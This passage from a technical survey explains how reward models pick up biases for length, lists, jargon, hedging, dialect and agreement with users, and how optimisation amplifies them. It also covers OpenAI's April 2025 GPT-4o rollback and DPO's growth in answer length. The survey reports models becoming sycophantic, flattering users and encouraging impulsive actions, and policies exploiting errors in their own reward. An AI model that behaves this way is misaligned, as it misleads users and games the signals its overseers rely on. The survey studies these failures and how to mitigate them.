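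Most of these choices probably weren't made by people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of the labels for each part of the dataset's first version, which differs slightly from the version in the bias study. People labelled about 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 73%. About half of ArmoRM's pairs concern mathematics. The dataset's builders had noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and they lowered some of its scores by hand. The 65.5% therefore largely reflects ArmoRM's preference for lists, which a reward model trained on these pairs then learns.

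The other results come from controlled pairs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues built so that the two answers would differ in one attribute. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the attribute, then rewrote that version to remove the attribute. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because any quirks from rewriting should appear in both. Each attribute had 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, three of the researchers judged the pairs.

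They scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork:

- The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.
- For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.
- The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, at about the same rate.
- The vague version scored higher in about 61% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half.
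- On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, although they still disagreed with people on about 41% of individual pairs.

Each attribute had around 90 usable human verdicts, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the 26-point gaps for length and jargon are not chance. Across all five attributes, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Commercial models acting as judges showed a different pattern, favouring the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

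Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed how strongly having more of an attribute correlated with winning. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated attributes, although they liked one of them, structure, a great deal. The reward model tended to score responses with more of these attributes moderately higher. Both numbers come from the controlled pairs, so the −0.12 does not describe the labels the reward models learned from.

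The training data explains the reward models' preference for jargon better than their preference for length. Jargon had a small advantage in the training labels, and the reward models favoured it far more often than people did. Length's correlation with winning was about the same in the training sample as in people's choices on the controlled pairs, where they picked the longer version only a third of the time. The labels therefore show little sign of a bias towards length that the reward models could have learned. Skywork even includes some 8,500 pairs from a collection designed to counteract such biases. The preference for length might come from a related feature that did have an advantage in the labels, or from somewhere other than the labels.

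Some controlled pairs also differ in more than the feature being tested. In one published example, the vague answer is a list of eight headed points, while the specific answer is continuous prose. Lists had the clearest advantage in the training labels, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. In another example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", which adds jargon as well as length.

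### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it from their data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models to see what remained. One is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are recent and score near the top of public rankings. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applied the same training pipeline to different base models, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

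| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, normal length | Same, correct answer padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |
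| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |

The length test uses school mathematics problems. For each problem, Fein and colleagues took a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (around 175 words), and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. An unbiased model should pick the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. DeBERTa failed to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones at normal length but chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was padded, which shows the familiar bias toward length. The four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, AllenAI's by 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

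The newer reward models may mainly penalize padding, or padded mathematics, rather than long answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the same four models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation probably reflects better content, not bias. A fairly small Llama model wrote the padded solutions, and any errors it introduced would also have lowered their scores.

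To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A reward model can reasonably score a plain correct answer above a hedged one, but it should still score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The effect was largest in mathematics, where the Llama-based Skywork model ranked a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, that model preferred the hedged one only 0.7% of the time. The crowdworkers described in the previous section also penalised uncertainty, perhaps because they disliked evasive answers, but these reward models penalise hedging even when the response answers the question.

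The sycophancy test adds the user's own guess to the question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a guess, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain a switch to the user's wrong one. The newer models switched in 24% to 58% of cases. When the user's guess was correct, DeBERTa favored it only 60% of the time and the smallest Skywork model 84%, although both had ranked the same answer highest without the guess. For these two, some of the apparent agreement with users may be general disruption from an extra sentence in the prompt.

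A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour an answer for being shown first or second, as a judge comparing two answers can. The order of the options within a multiple-choice question can still affect its accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 points, for the Llama-based Skywork model on general knowledge, to 27.7 points, for DeBERTa on mathematics. When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first.

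In the last test, Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models favor particular language models' writing styles. For each of ten language models, they measured how predictable an answer was to that model compared with the other nine, then correlated this with the reward across 4,800 answers written by 24 models. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. At that strength, similarity to one model's style would account for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers rank. Some of this may reflect quality rather than bias, because good answers are also more predictable to models that write better answers. Separating the two would require comparing answers with the same content written in different models' styles.

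Fein and colleagues used null-space projection, which removes single directions from a reward model's internal activations, to reduce the effects of length, hedging and option order. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less support for correct ones. They take this as a sign that reward models represent agreement together with useful information about quality.

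### Learned from the labels or inherited from the base model

A reward model starts from a pretrained, usually instruction-tuned language model, so its biases could come from that model rather than from the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they trained all four of their reward models on the same dataset. Further training on altered pairs (counterfactual augmentation) weakened several of the biases, but this doesn't show that the original preference data caused them.

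Researchers can test whether a bias comes from the labels or the base model by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If it comes from the labels, different base models trained on the same preference data should develop it, and changing the data should change the bias. If it comes from the base model, it should be measurable before preference training, differ between base models trained on the same preference data, and fade as training continues.

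Wang and colleagues estimated how each Skywork pair affected performance on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and trained a reward model again from the same Gemma base. They added no pairs and changed no labels. The retrained model relied much less on style. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. The gain is a little inflated because they chose the weights to produce this change on this benchmark, but it shows that the weighting of pairs within a dataset can largely determine a style bias. The same weights also worked on Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, but only partly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. How much a pair contributes to the bias therefore seems to depend on the model family as well as on the pair.

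The audit by Fein and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the effects of preference training and the base model. The Skywork and AllenAI reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27.5 points in how often they agree with a wrong suggestion, and by 17.5 points in the accuracy they lose to padding. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which share a training pipeline but are built on Llama and Qwen, differ by 7.1 and 6.4 points on the same measures. All three Skywork models in the audit share that pipeline, and all three penalise padding, whatever their base. Preference training therefore seems to matter more than the base model for these two biases, although this rests on very few models, and the two developers' methods differ in more than their data.

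A reward model's values depend a lot on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier observation about two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The method is to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to a question. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The paper tested ten leading reward models on 54 such questions, using word lists from psychology. The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected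 if the scores reflect values and not just familiar words.

The same split exists before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They also compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 combinations, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

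Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings to see whether preference data could remove the difference. With the roughly 77,000 pairs in Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. With another dataset, Unified Feedback, it took about 100,000 pairs to bring Gemma and Llama close together. A Qwen-based reward model leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with Gemma or Llama. They also found a large gap between two reward models that another group had trained on over 630,000 pairs, though that group's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

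These results are consistent with the previous section's point about mixed pairs. A dataset dominated by mathematics and coding contains few comparisons between an answer that values freedom and one that values love, so its labels provide little signal for changing the base model's ranking. In contrast, many pairs contain one answer with a list and one without. The labels should therefore have more influence than the base model on biases about common surface features, and less on biases about attributes that rarely vary within a pair. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring the same set of biases across several base models and several datasets at once.

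The results of the experiments on values may not generalise to reward models trained with other methods or on more data. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full training might override more of the base model. Their largest run also used about 106,000 pairs, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million.

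### Dialect

The source of dialect bias in reward models is still unclear. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and converted all the text into AAL using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. If the conversion preserves meaning, the better answer should stay the same.

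Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, the reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the number. When the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the number higher. All 17 models also scored answers converted to AAL lower than the originals, by between 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAL, so a policy trained on these rewards would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. AAL speakers should have some say in whether that is a fault, and Mire and colleagues mention a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

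The results on text that people wrote are much less clear. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 AAL passages, mostly from social media, each with a mainstream version by a human translator. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the AAL version and two showed no significant difference. The passages don't look much like chatbot answers and had no prompts, so they aren't an ideal test of reward models. But reviewers of the spelling rules rated the converted text only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the large effect on that text may be a penalty for odd spelling, not for the dialect.

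Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train these reward models and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. With almost no examples in the data, a reward model has to judge AAL using whatever it learned in pretraining, which can include racial bias. This could happen even if annotators didn't disfavour AAL, so the mechanism would differ from the ones behind length and lists.

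The DPO-trained models in the study offer a small clue about where the dialect gap comes from. Their scores are implicit rewards, which all start at zero, so any gap must have appeared during preference training. The three models with DPO in their names scored the text converted to AAL about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations lower, a slightly smaller gap than the typical model's. So at least in these three, the gap does not simply reflect which text the base model assigns a higher probability, although the base model still affects how training on mainstream English carries over to AAL.

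A better test would be to train one base model on two versions of a preference dataset that differ only in the share of conversations in AAL, with the same judgments of quality in both. If the gap shrank in the version with more AAL, missing data would be a large part of the cause. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much of the remaining gap depends on pretraining.

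## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward

A reward model that slightly favours an attribute can produce a policy that shows it almost every time. Shapira and colleagues worked out how this happens for sycophancy, tracing the bias from the annotators' choices to the reward and then to the policy. Their mathematics works for any attribute that an answer either has or lacks, so it applies to bulleted lists as well as to agreement. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below are converted from theirs.

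### From the labels to a reward gap

Answers to a prompt in which the user states a false belief can be divided into those that agree with the belief ($A=1$) and those that correct it ($A=0$). The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, with each answer weighted by how often the reference model writes it.

Only mixed pairs can create this gap. Without them, adding 5 to the reward of every agreeing answer would change none of the predicted choices, so the labels would not determine the gap.

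To summarise what annotators do on mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of their choices:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \mid A=1}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \mid A=0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the reference model. If the annotators' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, the best-fitting reward model reproduces every choice probability exactly, so the reward difference in each pair equals the log-odds of the choice. Averaging over the mixed pairs gives a reward gap of $B$. The learned reward is therefore higher on average for agreeing answers if and only if $B$ is positive.

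The average log-odds $B$ can be negative even when agreement wins most of its comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of these comparisons, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% overall, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the tenth answer's log-odds of −4.6 outweigh the other nine's 0.4 each. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average reward. A win rate such as the 65.5% for lists in Skywork is therefore only a rough guide to the gap.

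Real preferences may not fit Bradley-Terry. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, three of which beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best-fitting reward slightly favours correction although $B$ is clearly positive. They also show that if all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap can fall below $B$ by at most 0.22. With a bias of 0.4, the gap would therefore still be positive, but an average error of 4 points would mean this was no longer guaranteed.

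### From the reward gap to the policy

The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. These multipliers average 1 over the reference model's answers. The average of $A$ under the new policy is the average of $A$ times the multiplier under the old one, so the change in the average is a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

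Optimisation makes the attribute more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have larger exponentiated rewards. For an attribute that is simply present or absent, the result is easier to read as odds. Let $p$ be the reference model's rate of showing the attribute, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. Then

$$\frac{P_{\pi^*}(A=1)}{P_{\pi^*}(A=0)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

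Suppose annotators comparing two equally good answers pick the one with the attribute 60% of the time. The odds of that choice are 1.5, so the attribute adds $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ to the reward, and $m_1/m_0$ is 1.5 raised to the power $1/\beta$.

| β | Factor multiplying the odds | Final rate, starting from 50% | Final rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% |
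| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 97% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts with the attribute in 50% of its answers ends with it in 60%, which matches the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, the same preferences raise the odds to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the attribute appears in 98% of answers. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse", and the 40% of choices that went the other way have no effect on what the model writes.

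In the ideal solution, even large differences in quality between answers don't weaken the effect of such a small bonus if quality varies in the same way with and without the attribute. Quality then contributes the same factor to $m_1$ and $m_0$ and cancels. The policy improves the quality of its answers but still shows the attribute 98% of the time.

DPO has the same ideal solution, so the calculation applies to it too. Rescaling a separate reward model before reinforcement learning changes the effective β, so values of β are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale.

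### Reward tails

When optimisation is weak, the shift is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the average reward gap divided by β, so it has the same direction as the gap. In the 60% example at β = 1, this gives a rise of 10 percentage points, which is very close to the exact value. At smaller values of β, the exponential gives increasing weight to the best-scoring answers in each group, and the average gap no longer reliably predicts the shift.

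A modified version of a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues shows that stronger optimisation can reverse the change in agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of the corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1%, which are exceptionally clear, have a reward of 2. From a starting rate of 50%, optimising at β = 1 raises agreement to 72%. Under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.1, agreement falls below 1% because the policy writes almost nothing but the exceptionally clear corrections. Optimisation can likewise increase agreement on a prompt where the average reward favours correction, if a few agreeing answers have extreme scores. Such cases could arise in practice, since Shapira and colleagues plotted the reward scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found that the distributions were skewed to different degrees.

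The absurd agreeing answers described earlier pull the average reward of agreement below that of correction, but this reduces agreement only if β is above about 10, which is far weaker optimisation than anyone uses. At β = 0.1, the policy drops the absurd answers, promotes the other agreeing ones, and agrees 98% of the time. In practice, a few strongly disliked answers therefore offer little protection against the bias, even though a few strongly liked ones can determine how the policy behaves.

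### How often the starting model shows the attribute

The shift also depends on the starting rate. Shapira and colleagues note that the shift scales with $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows the attribute. They suggest that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, will hardly become more sycophantic. The table shows that the starting rate must be far below 1% for the shift to stay small. At β = 0.1, the 60% bias raises a starting rate of 1% to 37%, but raises a starting rate of 0.01% to only 0.6%.

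A model's confidence in an answer may also be a poor predictor of how easily it gives that answer up. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how strongly 13 checkpoints of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models favoured their own answer to a multiple-choice question, and then objected to it. When the objection named another option, most of the post-trained models gave up answers they strongly favoured nearly as readily as answers they weakly favoured. The covariance depends on the rate of agreement when the prompt includes the user's claim, and that rate can be high even when the model is confident of the fact.

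A starting rate close to 100% also leaves little room for preference training to increase a bias. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks after every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already sided with the user's stated opinion 80% to 92% of the time. Preference training then raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

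These results weaken the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They are consistent with the covariance result, which allows a rise or a fall depending on the reward. Percentage-point changes near 100% also understate the change in odds. In the Tülu 3 family, DPO raised agreement with opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubles the odds, a larger effect than the 60% bias would have at β = 1. The starting models may also have acquired some of their sycophancy indirectly from preference training, because Yang and colleagues note that larger models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

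### Why training may stop short

All the percentages in the table describe an ideal policy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) divides the gap between a trained policy and the human answers it should resemble into two parts. The first comes from the objective itself, and the second from the policy falling short of the objective's optimum. This shortfall has three sources: too few labels to estimate the preferences, a network that can't represent the optimal policy, and training that ends too early. More data can shrink the shortfall only if the network and the training procedure are good enough.

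Stopping training before the policy reaches its optimum can limit how much of a label bias it learns. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the 60% bias shifts the log-odds of the attribute by 4. A run with a low learning rate and a single pass over the data may make only part of that shift, and the attribute's final rate will then depend on the length of the run as well as on β. Measuring the shortfall requires a planted bias, because the optimum is unknown for natural labels.

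Bhattacharjee and colleagues watched a bias grow during online training. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge model favour sycophantic answers, and had a Claude model write a grading rubric for each. Claude's instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric had a counterpart that rewarded the opposite of its value. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama against each rubric with GRPO.

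After 10 steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the counterparts. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was still growing when training stopped. The effect is small given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. It is unclear whether these runs stopped far from their optimum, because the size of the reward gap under each rubric is unknown.

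### Best-of-N selection

A reward model can also amplify a bias without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. If $U$ is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than a given answer, that answer beats N−1 rivals with probability $U^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues prove that the attribute's rate changes by

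$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

This has the same form as the result for training, except that a power of the reward's rank replaces the exponential of the reward, and it is exact for the procedure people use in practice. Only the order of the scores matters, as in the previous section's example of a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer. In the 60% example with answers of identical quality, the selected answer therefore lacks the attribute only if all N answers lack it. If half of all answers have the attribute to begin with, 75% of selected answers have it when N is two and 94% when N is four.

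Differences in quality help here. If answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises the rate from 50% to only about 56%.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user by giving the same model different instructions. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

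The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A reward model that ignored agreement would be expected to favour the agreeing answers on about 50% of prompts, so these models favoured the correction on most prompts. Optimisation will make the policy worse on the large minority where they favoured agreement.

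One instruction asked for support of the user's view and the other for factual accuracy, so the two sets of answers may differ in warmth, confidence and length as well as in content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gap may reflect style, and they didn't control for length. At least one of their prompts, in which the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue, has no wrong answer to correct.

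Next, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on new answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. This matches the theory's prediction, but the test is easier than it may sound because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result does show that a gap measured on answers written to a specification carries over to answers that another model writes without one.

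A PPO-trained version of the same Llama model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one, though this is a weaker check on a single pair of models. The share of prompts with a positive gap can't predict the overall change, because a prompt with a large gap and a starting rate near 50% contributes far more to that change than one where the model rarely agrees.

### Bias from pairs about something else

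The analysis treats every prompt separately and lets the reward take any value. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns from one kind of comparison can change its behaviour on another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

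The model was asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and each answer was then challenged in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. Yet in training pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Judging by these pairs, DPO should have made the model more willing to correct users.

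The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. In about half the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer, the practice that Lambert describes. The larger model gives way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way at a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

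Hardly any of the training pairs contain a user disputing a fact, and none show a model giving in to the user. Blank and colleagues suggest that DPO learns what separates one writer from the other and applies it to situations the data never covered. On this account, the reward is in effect the log of the ratio between the two writers' probabilities for a response. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

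The covariance result still holds despite this finding, because it applies to whatever reward the policy ends up optimising. However, the link from labels to reward fails. Mixed pairs determine the gap only on prompts like those in the data, so finding no bias in those pairs doesn't show that the reward is unbiased elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from the same DPO stage when they challenged the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. Their challenges escalated from simple disagreement to invented citations, and the model gave way to 60.5% of them before DPO and 63.8% after. The size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the test. Yao and colleagues found that models defer to a claim in the question even before any post-training, while the tendency to drop an answer after a bare objection mostly appears later. A test that mixes the two behaviours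 can therefore hide a change in one of them.

### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

If the reward favours agreement, the obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues asked how much to subtract so as to lose as little as possible of what the reward teaches. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the reference model does, they looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum. There is exactly one, and it is the optimal policy for the corrected reward

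$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false claim. In the 60% example, λ is 0.41 at every β, which equals the bonus that the annotators' bias added, and the rate stays at 50%. Where optimisation would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect on the policy. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers or of any two corrections, so it preserves the reward model's quality distinctions within each group, along with the model's other biases, if any.

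Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single λ, which keeps average agreement across all prompts with false claims at its starting level. Both versions need a detector for explicit and implied agreement, and a way to identify false claims. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

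They did not test the penalty in training, but they support the general idea by citing Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a signal for agreement from the reward. Neither group compared the minimal penalty with a cruder one, so its practical advantage is unknown. The penalty is also meant only to prevent an increase in sycophancy, so a reference model that already sides with the user 90% of the time would satisfy the constraint without changing.

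### The GPT-4o rollback

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Chatbot users' ratings are this kind of feedback, and they were involved in a well-known failure in April 2025.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

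According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

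The covariance result makes this explanation plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.4 higher than agreement, and the user signal scores agreement 0.6 higher than correction. With weights of 70% and 30%, the combined reward favours correction by 0.1. With equal weights, it favours agreement by 0.1. If the model starts out agreeing 50% of the time and β = 0.1, the ideal policy agrees 27% of the time under the first set of weights and 73% under the second. In this invented example, a modest reweighting reverses the model's behaviour without changing either signal.

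The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. If users share a preference for agreement, asking more of them which version they prefer will not reveal it.

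OpenAI's account is limited evidence about cause. It comes from the only people who could inspect the training run, and they named user feedback as a likely contributor, against their own interest. But they called this an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and they did not quantify the new signal's weight or how strongly it favoured agreement. Isolating the signal's effect would require repeating the same update without the ratings, and OpenAI describes no such run.

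## Why DPO makes answers longer, and the corrections built for length

DPO can train a model to write answers much longer than those in its training data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The chosen answers were on average about 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in TL;DR. After training, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

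Part of the cause is the labels. Another part may be DPO's loss, which adds up a quantity over every token of an answer.

### A small preference for length

The amplification described in the previous section also applies to length. Suppose the labels imply a reward of 0.001 for every extra token. An answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good rival then wins 52.5% of the time, a bias too small to notice in a few hundred labels. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05. If the learned reward keeps rising beyond the lengths in the data, the policy will favour answers longer than any the annotators saw. Answers can therefore become much longer even if the loss has no flaw.

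Park and colleagues looked for this kind of extrapolation in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits errors in its own reward outside the training data, much as an RLHF policy exploits a separate reward model.

Some of that correlation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. In text a policy writes itself, tokens are on average more probable under the policy than under the reference model, because the average log-ratio is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. A longer answer has more of these tokens, so its implicit reward tends to be higher even if the policy has no preference for length. The policies did write unusually long answers, but the 30% to 46% doesn't measure how much a learned preference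 for length contributed.

### The sum over tokens

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the DPO margin is a difference between two sums:

$$u = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \rho_t(y_l)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for token $t$ to the reference model's, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers.

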